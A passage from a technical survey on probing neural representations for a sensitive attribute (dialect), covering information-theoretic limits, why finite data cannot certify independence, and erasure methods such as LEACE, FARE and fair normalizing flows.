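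She also has to know that training came close to the best probe in the family. The theorem is about the lowest average loss that any probe in the family reaches on the sample, so if her training stopped 0.03 bits above that, she has to add 0.03 bits to her limit. She can check this for a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, because the loss has no false minima and she can calculate how far her loss is from the minimum. There is usually no such check for a probe with a hidden layer. Finally, the posts must come from the same population as the posts the claim is about.

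### Why the limit does not extend to richer probes

Enlarging a family of probes never raises the lowest cross-entropy it can achieve. For ordinary probes, usable information therefore stays the same or rises as the family grows, but it cannot exceed the mutual information. An upper limit on usable information for linear probes therefore does not apply to probes with hidden layers.

She could apply the theorem to a richer family, but the complexity term would be larger, so she would need more posts. If she allowed every possible function, the theorem would give no useful limit, and estimating mutual information from samples has its own difficulties.

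Xu and colleagues tested how well protecting a sensitive attribute against one family of predictors also protects it against others. On three common fairness datasets, where the attribute was gender, age or both, they trained representations to minimise the information about it that a given family could use. One family predicted the attribute by a weighted vote among training examples, and the other two were neural networks with two and three layers. The researchers then used every family to try to predict the attribute from each representation.

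The representations usually leaked less to the family used as their adversary than to any other. In one case, training against the voting family had evenly mixed the vectors of people with different sensitive attributes, as intended, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

### How many examples a probe needs

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, however hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure the effort of finding a good probe. In their setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use shorter codes for the labels that a probe predicts are more likely, so a better probe makes the message shorter. The message's length is the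 probe's cross-entropy summed over all the labels. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length also has to include the effort of learning it.

Their online code does this without transmitting the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
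3. Alice and Bob separately train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, which roughly doubles the number of labels sent.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

In symbols, if the first block has *t*₁ labels and *q*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the length is:

*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their representations)

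The code is short if a probe can learn the pattern from few examples, because Alice then saves bits on nearly all the blocks.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using the same language model, ELMo, and a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's vectors before the model takes the rest of the sentence into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
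|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the random tags was about 1.7 times as long, which shows that the probe needed more examples to learn them. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was always shorter for the real ones. A second code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones.

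Code length thus distinguishes patterns a probe picks up quickly from those it has to memorise. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used the online code to measure how hard it is to recover demographic attributes from the representations of text classifiers. A longer code after scrubbing means the attribute has become harder for this type of probe to learn, but it doesn't show that the attribute has been removed.

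The code may be long even when the probe works. Suppose the auditor has 20,000 balanced posts, so that sending the dialect labels without a probe takes 20,000 bits. A probe with 300 weights, trained on the first few hundred posts, overfits and makes confident mistakes, and the first 2,500 labels take an average of 1.6 bits each. The probe then improves, and the other 17,500 take an average of 0.95 bits each. The total is 20,625 bits, more than Alice would need without a probe. Yet the cross-entropy on the later posts is below 1 bit per label, which is evidence that the representation carries information about dialect. An auditor who uses this method should therefore check the code length of each block as well as the total.

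The code length also depends on the type of probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which still uses the method, defines the shortest achievable code relative to a given class of models. For linear probes on the parity problem, that code is never shorter than the labels sent directly, however much data Alice and Bob have.

### Information that depends on the data seen

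Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the number of labelled examples part of the definition of information. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities for its possible weights) and updates it with each example. After the agent has seen a dataset *d* of *N* examples, its Bayesian mutual information is:

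*I*(*R* → *Z* | *d*) = *H*(*Z* | *d*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*, *d*)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies that compare the agent's predictions with how often each outcome actually occurs, first without the vector and then with it. Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors under which the vector initially makes no difference, so the measure starts at zero.

Unlike mutual information, Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because an agent with mistaken beliefs may predict worse after seeing the vector. Suppose posts about sport are equally common in both dialects, but an agent believes that two-thirds of sport posts are in AAE and two-thirds of other posts are in SAE. The agent's cross-entropy would be 1 bit if it ignored the topic, but is 1.08 bits when it relies on the topic. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.08 bits, even though the true information is zero. A negative estimate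 in this framework describes what the agent has learned so far.

Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the agent with ordinary neural probes and a penalty on large weights. They ran 50 experiments for each task and language, with training sets from a single example to the whole corpus. When the probes had little training data for predicting how an English word relates to its grammatical parent, BERT and two of its variants had negative information because the probes overfitted the models' high-dimensional vectors. The simpler fastText vectors had positive information with the same amount of data.

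The researchers also tested vectors assigned to words at random. Probes learned to predict English parts of speech much more slowly from these than from fastText, but with enough data the results came close. This agrees with the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so hold the same information about its part of speech. A researcher who had stopped early would have seen a large difference and might have mistaken slow learning for missing information.

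With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to the true mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and otherwise to the usable information for that family of beliefs, under certain technical conditions. But the length of an online code keeps growing with the dataset. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer Bayesian mutual information partly for this reason, and partly because its whole curve, plotted against the amount of data, shows how quickly a probe can learn.

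In the dialect audit, such a curve helps interpret a null result but cannot show that the representation is free of dialect. If two numbers carry dialect jointly, the curve for linear probes will never settle above zero. The curve for a richer probe will eventually rise, but until then it may look the same as the curve for a representation without dialect. A flat curve up to 20,000 posts suggests that someone with the same kind of probe and no more labelled data would also learn little about dialect, but the company cannot infer from it what someone with 200,000 posts could learn.

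## Why finite data cannot certify independence without assumptions

Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds what one stated family of probes can extract. Certifying that dialect is absent would require ruling out every possible way of reading it from the vector. No statistical procedure, with or without probes, can do this reliably from data alone, however many posts an auditor collects, unless the representation has very few possible values.

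### A trillion cells with random labels

Suppose the auditor has a procedure that takes *N* posts, each with its vector and dialect label, and either issues a certificate of absence or does not. She requires only that, if the vector fully determines the dialect, the procedure issues the certificate at most 5% of the time. This is a weak requirement, because it covers only the strongest possible dependence.

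The proof compares two imaginary worlds:

1. Divide the space of possible vectors into *m* cells, so that a random post is equally likely to fall into each. If 40 of the 300 numbers varied independently, cutting each at its median would already give 2⁴⁰ cells, about 1.1 trillion.
2. In the first world, flip a fair coin for each cell and write "AAE" or "SAE" in a table. Every post has the dialect that the table lists for its cell. The vector determines the dialect, so the procedure issues its certificate at most 5% of the time whatever the table, and therefore also on average over all tables.
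3. In the second world, flip a new coin for every post, regardless of its vector. Dialect is now truly absent from the representation.
4. If no two of the *N* posts share a cell, every post in the first world also has its own coin flip. The data then look exactly like data from the second world, and the procedure cannot treat them differently.
5. The worlds differ only when two posts share a cell. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of posts, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/*m*.

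Together, these steps give:

P(certificate when dialect is absent) ≤ 5% + *N*(*N* − 1)/(2*m*)

With 10,000 posts and 10¹² cells, the last term is about 0.00005, so the procedure certifies a clean model at most 5.005% of the time. Collecting more posts does not help, because the proof works for any number of cells. Ten million posts would often share cells if there were only 10¹², but with 10²⁰ cells the last term is 0.0000005. The limit is therefore 5% for every sample size, which the auditor could match by ignoring the posts and certifying one model in 20 at random.

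Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) set a stronger version as an exercise in their draft textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The 5% limit holds for every relationship between vectors and labels, provided that no single vector has a positive probability of occurring. For example, even if the vector predicts dialect correctly for only 60% of posts, the auditor cannot reliably certify that the vector does not fully determine dialect.

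The result also applies to upper limits on mutual information. Suppose a procedure reports an upper limit that is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution. In the world with a random table, the vector carries almost exactly 1 bit about dialect, the maximum possible. The reported limit can therefore be noticeably below 1 bit only about 5% of the time, even when the true information is zero.

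### Real networks are not random tables

One could object that no trained network would store dialect like this. Networks often store information in simple forms. Othello-GPT, for example, stored "mine" and "yours" in a form that a linear probe could read. A network with a billion weights also could not memorise a trillion random labels.

These are good reasons to expect a simpler pattern, but a certificate that relies on them needs an assumption as well as data. Suppose the auditor assumes that if the vector determines dialect, two posts with very similar vectors share a dialect at least 90% of the time. She finds 100 separate pairs of such posts, and only 52 match. Under her assumption, this would be extremely unlikely if the vector determined dialect, so she can confidently rule that out. But in a random table with small enough cells, about half the pairs would match even though the vector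 does determine dialect. Her conclusion depends on the assumption, which she cannot check with the same data, so she should state it in her report. She would need a stronger assumption or more pairs to exclude weaker dependence.

Assuming that the network is limited in size is not enough to certify independence. This assumption rules out most random tables, but not a short rule whose output looks random, such as the encryption in the previous section.

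The auditor also cannot avoid the problem by using richer probes as she collects more posts. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains why by splitting a classifier's error into two parts. Estimation error comes from limited data, and it shrinks at a guaranteed minimum rate for every distribution as data grows. Approximation error is the gap between the best classifier in the family and the best possible one. Without assumptions about the distribution, it can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the family grows. The auditor can therefore work out how many posts a given family needs, but not how rich the family has to be.

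The proof does not apply when a representation has so few cells that posts often share one. However, *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (2026) shows that the number of samples required by one class of independence tests grows with the number of cells.

### Proving that dialect is present

The auditor needs no such assumption to show that dialect is present. In a permutation test, she computes a score of how closely the vectors and dialect labels are related, then shuffles the labels among the posts many times and recomputes the score after each shuffle. If dialect is independent of the vectors, the real labelling is like one more random shuffle, so its score ranks among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this holds for every distribution and every choice of score.

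Some tests of this kind will also eventually detect any dependence. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a proof that a suitable sequence of tests makes only finitely many mistakes as the number of posts grows without limit, while keeping the false alarm rate below 5% at every sample size.

But the auditor cannot tell when she has enough posts. With a trillion cells, she would need about 1.4 million posts before she could expect even one pair to share a cell, and a finer table would require more. *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (2020) proves more generally that, even if the dependence is known to exceed a stated strength, no valid test has power that approaches 100% uniformly over all such cases as the sample grows. The paper therefore considers only dependence that varies smoothly.

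### Dialect beyond what sentiment implies

Plain independence is also the wrong target when the attribute correlates with legitimate content. In the company's skewed data, for example, sentiment alone predicts dialect. The auditor wants to know whether the vector contains information about dialect beyond what the legitimate content provides. If it does not, the vector and dialect are conditionally independent given that content.

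If the auditor takes a post's content to be its task label, she can easily reduce the question to the earlier one. She separates the positive posts from the negative ones and shuffles dialect labels only within each group. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, point out that this reduction is possible when the conditioning variable has only two values. It also works for other discrete variables, but only if their values repeat. If she conditioned on a post's exact wording and every post was different, each group would contain a single post and she would have nothing to shuffle.

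However, the task label may be too coarse. Suppose the positive SAE posts in the sample happen to be more enthusiastic than the positive AAE posts. A vector that records enthusiasm then predicts dialect even among positive posts, so the test flags it, even though enthusiasm is legitimate evidence of sentiment. The auditor could avoid this by conditioning on a continuous score for how positive each post is, but then no two posts would have exactly the same score.

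Shah and Peters proved that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the vector and dialect are conditionally independent, then its power is at most 5% against every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally dependent. The same is true for any other false-alarm limit and any sample size, even if all the variables are restricted to a bounded range. Only the conditioning variable has to be continuous, so the result also covers a two-valued attribute such as dialect.

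The proof encodes one variable in the late digits of another. Suppose the vector and dialect are dependent given the sentiment score. The proof rounds each score to ten decimal places and records the dialect in the eleventh, with 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE. The score of an AAE post might change from 0.7314620518 to 0.73146205181. The new score determines the dialect, so the vector adds no information about it, and the two are now conditionally independent given that score. A valid test must therefore fail to reject independence on the altered data at least 95% of the time. If the test cannot detect such a small change, it must fail to reject equally often on the original data, where the variables are dependent. If a test is sensitive to the eleventh decimal place, the proof records the dialect in a later one.

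Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a shorter proof, which uses the same count of shared pairs as the random table.

Because the power of such a test cannot exceed its false-alarm limit, a null result from it is almost no evidence of conditional independence.

| What the auditor conditions on | Is there a useful test that is valid for every distribution? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Shuffle dialect labels among all posts |
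| A label with few values | Yes | Shuffle within each label |
| A continuous score | No | Add an assumption, such as smoothness |

Even in the first two rows, the test can only prove that dependence is present.

### Assumptions that make a conditional test possible

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lists several assumptions that make useful tests possible. The auditor might know the general form of the relationship, that it has a certain shape, or how one of the variables is distributed for each value of the conditioning score. She might also assume that the distributions change smoothly with the score.

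Smoothness allows her to group posts with similar scores into bins and shuffle labels within each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of this test is at most:

α + *Lh*√(2*n*)

Here α is the intended rate, *n* is the number of posts and *h* is the width of a bin. *L* limits how quickly the distribution of the shuffled variable may change with the score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, *L* is 1 and the auditor has 10,000 posts. To keep the extra false alarms within one percentage point, she needs roughly 14,000 bins, each no wider than about 0.00007. If the scores are evenly spread, about 3,500 pairs of posts will share a bin, so she can still shuffle some posts within bins. But if she conditions on two such scores, she needs about 200 million bins and should not expect any two posts to share one.

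This bound covers the worst case, and the bins can be chosen after the scores are known. Chen and colleagues analyse tests of this kind, such as those that pair each post with a close neighbour. Under their smoothness conditions, pairing reduces power by at most a constant factor compared with the best possible test.

### False alarms and misses in practice

A real sentiment score is unlikely to hide dialect in its eleventh decimal place. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such constructions do not explain why popular tests often fail on ordinary data. The paper studies regression-based tests. In the dialect audit, such a test would predict dialect from the sentiment score, predict the network's activations from the same score, and check whether the two predictions' errors are related.

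They traced the difficulty to the predictions. If the auditor knew the true averages that the regressions estimate, she could run a valid test with useful power. In practice both regressions make mistakes, and if they make similar mistakes at the same scores, their errors will be related even when the vector and dialect are conditionally independent. In one simulation, the test raised a false alarm 21% of the time when the regressions and the dependence measure used the same components of the conditioning variable. Using different components lowered that rate to 10%, but the test then missed real dependence 8% of the time instead of never.

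Collecting more test posts can make false alarms more common. If the regressions do not improve as posts are added, even a small error they share will eventually look significant. Shah and Peters proposed a regression-based test, the generalised covariance measure, and showed that the product of its two regressions' average squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/*n*.

That test can also miss a strong signal, because it averages the relationship between the errors over all scores. Suppose one activation is higher for AAE posts at low sentiment scores and higher for SAE posts at high ones. The two effects can average to zero. In a study of this kind of cancellation, He and colleagues found that a test could detect the signal by comparing posts with similar scores. The range of scores it compares has to suit the signal, because too wide a range blurs the effect and too narrow a range leaves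 too few posts.

Choosing the range that seems to give the test the most power can increase false alarms. When He and colleagues trained the regressions on 200 examples, the false-alarm rate rose sharply for some ranges, and their selection method tended to favour those ranges. With 1,000 training examples, false alarms stayed under control at every range they tried. An auditor who uses such a test should therefore report how accurate both regressions were, as well as whether the test found anything.

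### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the one Shah and Peters required. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or lower as the sample grows. But how large the sample must be depends on the distribution, so at any given sample size some distributions may still have a false-alarm rate above 55%.

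For some questions, a good test can meet this weaker guarantee. The *t*-test, a standard check of whether an average is zero, meets it for every distribution with finite variance and detects any nonzero average with enough data. Yet no useful test of whether an average is zero can limit false alarms for all these distributions at the same sample size. Researchers had wondered whether conditional independence was similar, and two earlier papers claimed results that would have settled the matter, but their proofs contained errors.

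Sutherland showed that no sequence of tests with the weaker 5% guarantee can reliably detect every conditional dependence, even with unlimited data. For any margin above 5%, however small, there is a conditionally dependent distribution for which the tests' limiting power stays within that margin.

To picture part of the proof, imagine the range of sentiment scores divided into many narrow stripes. In odd-numbered stripes, all posts are in AAE and a certain activation is low; in even-numbered stripes, all posts are in SAE and the activation is high. Given the exact score, the activation reveals nothing more about dialect. But if the stripes are too narrow for the test to distinguish, the activation seems to reveal dialect perfectly, and the stripes can be made that narrow however many posts the auditor has.

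The result is less severe than Shah and Peters's, because tests with the weaker guarantee can have some power against every kind of dependence. Sutherland constructs one using a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, that is zero only under conditional independence. The auditor chooses a threshold δ, and with unlimited data the test's power approaches:

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

With α at 5% and δ at 0.1, the power approaches 100% if Δ is at least 0.1, but only 14.5% if Δ is 0.01. Gradually lowering the threshold δ as the sample grows would make the test eventually detect every dependence. But for some conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate would then repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 100% as the sample grew.

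These statements are about unlimited data, so an auditor with 10,000 posts cannot use them to calculate her test's false-alarm rate or power without further assumptions.

### A separate limit on proving that information is present

Another theorem about mutual information is easy to confuse with these results, but it concerns how much information an auditor can prove is present. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that turns *N* samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution. They proved that for *N* ≥ 50, and whatever distribution the samples come from, the reported bound satisfies the following with probability at least 0.96:

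lower bound ≤ 2 ln *N* + 5

With 10,000 posts, the cap is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dialect carries at most 1 bit, so the cap does not affect the dialect audit. The random table is the obstacle to a useful upper bound on information; the cap does not limit how small such a bound can be.

The cap arises because a sample gives little evidence about how many rare outcomes exist. If 10,000 sampled posts are all different, they might come from a practically endless variety of posts or from a few billion equally likely ones, since few samples of this size would contain a repeat in either case. A lower bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for the smaller variety, which contains less information.

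The cap matters for attributes much richer than dialect, such as the full wording of a post. If a representation held 300 bits about the wording, an auditor would need at least about 10⁴⁴ posts to be likely to get a guaranteed lower bound that high. The same cap applies to her probe-based lower bounds if she adjusts them for sampling error in a way that is valid for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large amounts of information as the difference between two entropies. This worked better in their experiments, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

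## Representations built so that absence can be proved

An auditor can only examine the vectors a network produces, but a developer may be able to change them. She can edit them so that a stated family of probes provably learns nothing about the spurious feature, or allow so few different vectors that she can work out the best possible guess of the feature from each one. The first guarantee holds only for that family of probes, and the second depends on limiting the representation.

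### Guardedness as a property of the data

Elazar and Goldberg used "guarded" for an attribute that their classifiers had failed to predict. Later work instead defines an attribute as guarded if no member of a stated probe family can predict it better than a constant guess. For probes scored by cross-entropy, this means that the family's usable information about the attribute is zero. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also allows a weaker version, in which the usable information is below a small amount ε, and distinguishes guardedness in the whole population from guardedness in one dataset.

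### Equal means and linear probes

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean vector. If the average AAE vector equals the average SAE vector in all 300 numbers, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never greater than the average of the losses at those scores.

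The proof that equal means are enough has three steps:

1. Take any linear probe. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on AAE posts is at least the loss of its average score on them. The same is true for SAE posts.
2. Because the probe is linear, its average score on AAE posts is the score it gives to the average AAE vector.
3. If the two average vectors are equal, both dialects have the same average score. The probe then does no better than a constant guess at that score.

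The converse also holds. The best constant guess is a linear probe with all its weights at zero. If the mean vectors differ, moving the weights slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits vectors to meet this condition:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the mean of all the vectors. *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. It moves the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, of all edits that equalise the group means using a linear map and a constant shift.

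Removing a feature can have little effect on task accuracy. After Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could only guess at gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Later methods build on the same condition. SPLINCE, for example, also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* derives both methods as special cases of a broader framework.

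### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose that after erasure each post's vector consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. Both have a mean of 0 in both dialects, but their standard deviation is 1 for AAE posts and 3 for SAE posts. Because the means are equal, the vectors are linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy will give every post a 50% chance of being AAE.

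A quadratic probe can add the squares of the two numbers instead. If it predicts SAE whenever the sum is above 5, it is right for about 92% of AAE posts and 76% of SAE posts, or 84% overall.

Linear guardedness also does not limit the accuracy of a hand-picked linear rule, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A rule that predicts SAE whenever the first number is above 1.6 is right for about 62% of posts. If the company's sentiment classifier used the same cut-off, it would label about 5% of AAE posts and 30% of SAE posts positive. The theorem guarantees only that the two dialects have the same average score.

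### Fitting data and new data

LEACE equalises the means of the posts used to fit it. On those posts, a fully trained linear probe must give every post the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that developers who run this check on the fitting data learn nothing about new data, because the result holds by construction.

The group means of new posts differ slightly from those of the fitting posts, so some difference between the groups survives erasure. The paper shows that if the original signal was strong, the square of this difference is proportional to *d*/*n*, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting posts. As a rough estimate, suppose the two dialects are equally common and the 300 rescaled numbers are independent and normally distributed. With 20,000 fitting posts, the group means would still differ by about 0.24 standard deviations,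 and the best possible linear probe would be right on about 55% of new posts. With 2,000 fitting posts, the difference would be about 0.77 standard deviations and the probe would be right on about 65%.

The developer could make a claim about new posts by measuring usable information on fresh posts and applying Xu and colleagues' bound, but that bound is loose. Ravfogel and colleagues left it to future work to determine exactly what guarantees a finite dataset supports.

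### Erasure that makes dialect readable among similar posts

When the attribute correlates with the task, equalising the overall means can put dialect into a score that was free of it. In the company's data, 80% of AAE posts are negative and 80% of SAE posts are positive. Suppose a linear score for sentiment is +1 for every positive post and −1 for every negative one, whatever the dialect. Its average is −0.6 for AAE and +0.6 for SAE. An eraser could equalise these averages by raising every AAE score by 0.6 and lowering every SAE score by 0.6:

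| Post | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| AAE, positive | 1 | 1.6 |
| SAE, positive | 1 | 0.4 |
| AAE, negative | −1 | −0.4 |
| SAE, negative | −1 | −1.6 |

Both dialects now average zero, but anyone who knows that a post is positive can read its dialect from the score.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is general. If the task and the attribute are associated, a representation can be linearly guarded both overall and among posts with the same task label only if the average vectors for the different task labels are also equal. Linear probes can then no longer learn the task either. SPLINCE has the same problem.

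The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the group means within each task label and keeps whatever can be inferred about the attribute from the label. The researchers tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of about 0.89.

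After ordinary LEACE, attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the vectors did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. An auditor who saw only the second result might have concluded that the vectors revealed nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis did. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Its guarantee still covers only linear probes and the fitting data.

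### Protection against one kernel

A developer could try to defeat quadratic probes by applying linear erasure to an expanded set of features, such as the squares and products of the original numbers. Kernels are functions that let a linear method work with such features without listing them all. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used several kernels to try to erase gender from GloVe word embeddings. Before erasure, probes had predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

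For each kernel, they trained a projection to remove one direction from the expanded features, against a classifier trained to recover gender. They then trained a neural network to convert the projected features back into ordinary word vectors, and trained new classifiers to predict gender from those vectors. The table gives the new classifiers' average accuracies.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Attacker with a polynomial kernel and its own fixed settings | Attacker with one hidden layer |
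|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |

Even in the polynomial row, changing the attacker's settings raised its accuracy from 59% to 98%. Changing the kernel or its settings changes the features, so removing gender from one set of features does not remove it from another. Combining several kernels did not help against the hidden-layer attacker either.

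A standard test of whether male and female names are associated with stereotyped words gave misleading results. The measured bias fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, but the hidden-layer attacker could still recover gender almost perfectly.

These results date from 2022. Some newer nonlinear methods have brought particular probes close to chance, but this does not prove that every nonlinear probe would fail. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding an attribute from all nonlinear probes without destroying other content is computationally intractable, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arise. Their worst case is an encrypted attribute, as in the RSA example.

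### What later classifiers can recover

Developers often erase an attribute and then train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors, hoping that its decisions will ignore the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that this depends on how many classes the new classifier has. (A log-linear model is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.)

Suppose the edited vectors form four equally common clusters centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Posts in the first and third clusters are in AAE, and the others are in SAE. This is the parity problem again, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does not detect the dialect.

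Now suppose the company sorts posts into four topics, using the four cluster centres as the weights for the topic scores. A post at (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier assigns it to the first topic. Each cluster gets its own topic, so anyone who sees the topic knows the dialect. Each score is a linear function of the vector, but choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier can recover almost the full bit of information whenever straight boundaries divide the vectors into regions that each contain only one group.

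For a classifier with two classes, they prove that if the representation is guarded to level ε, the predicted label cannot leak more than ε. But the proof assumes a probe family that outputs only two probabilities, one on each side of a cut-off. This matters because, as noted earlier, a suitable cut-off gets three of the four clusters right. Vectors like these are guarded against linear probes that can output any probability, but not against the family the proof assumes.

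Belrose and colleagues' experiment with biographies shows that a classifier trained on edited vectors can still be biased. They measured the difference between genders in how often a classifier correctly identified a person's profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158.

### Counting posts in fifty cells

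The random-table proof needed far more cells than posts. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does the opposite, with an encoder that can output only a small number of different vectors. All inputs in a cell get the same vector, so a classifier learns only which cell an input came from. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess the group that is relatively more common in that cell.

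Suppose the company collects 10,000 posts, half in each dialect, and its encoder spreads them evenly over 50 cells, with about 200 posts in each. If half the posts in a cell are in AAE, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 7 percentage points. To be 95% confident in all 50 intervals at once, the company needs 99.9% confidence in each, which widens the margin to about 12 points.

If every cell had a measured share of exactly 50%, the company could certify that no classifier identifies dialect with more than about 62% accuracy. This also limits a classifier's demographic parity distance, which is the difference between the two dialect groups' rates of positive decisions. That distance is at most 2b − 1, where b is the best adversary's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two groups). Here the limit is about 24 percentage points, and with a million posts it would fall to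 about 2.3 points.

FARE's actual procedure also allows for error in its estimates of how common each group and each cell is. It divides a total error probability of 5% among these estimates, and it keeps the data for the cell estimates separate from the data used to build the encoder. The certificate assumes that the samples are independent and come from the population to which the claim applies, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

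The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into cells through a series of tests on their features. Training favours tests that help predict the task label while keeping the sensitive groups mixed in each cell. On a health dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on one such representation reached 79.3% task accuracy, with a measured demographic parity distance of 26.2% against a certified limit of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

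A limit of 39.1% is far from proof of absence, since it allows an adversary to reach a balanced accuracy of nearly 70%. The researchers report that the best accuracy with their encoder was within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy without any fairness restriction. But representations with stronger certificates often lose more accuracy. When the researchers reused representations for new tasks, one had a certified limit of 73%, although the measured distance was at most 20%.

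### Encoders that can run backwards

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) obtained limits for continuous vectors by instead requiring the encoder to be a normalizing flow, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed. A developer who knows how likely each input is can then calculate exactly how likely each output vector is.

The method uses one flow for each sensitive group and trains the flows to produce similar distributions of vectors. The best adversary guesses the group in which a given vector is more likely. If the two groups are equally common, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ measures the distance between the groups' distributions. No classifier of any kind can exceed this accuracy. If the distributions are identical, Δ is zero and the adversary is right half the time.

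But in practice the developer has to estimate how likely each input is, and the guarantee applies to the estimated distributions. If the estimate for each group is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true Δ exceeds the estimated Δ by at most ε. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often impractical to compute. Their guarantee for the real population therefore depends on an assumption, as *FARE* points out.

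They compared their method with three adversarial ones on Adult, a standard fairness dataset:

| Method | Task accuracy | Adversary from the family used in training | Adversary from outside it | Limit for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

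MaxEnt-ARL is another case in which an adversary at chance during training was no evidence that the information had been removed. With flows, the strongest attack stayed just below the calculated limit, and task accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points. On the health dataset, flows reduced a classifier's demographic parity distance from 0.39 to 0.08, but accuracy fell by 3.9%.

Each group has its own flow, so the company would need to know the dialect of every new post before encoding it. The vectors also keep all the information in the input, so someone who knows the group and its flow can recover the input by running the flow backwards.

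### A model that has already been trained

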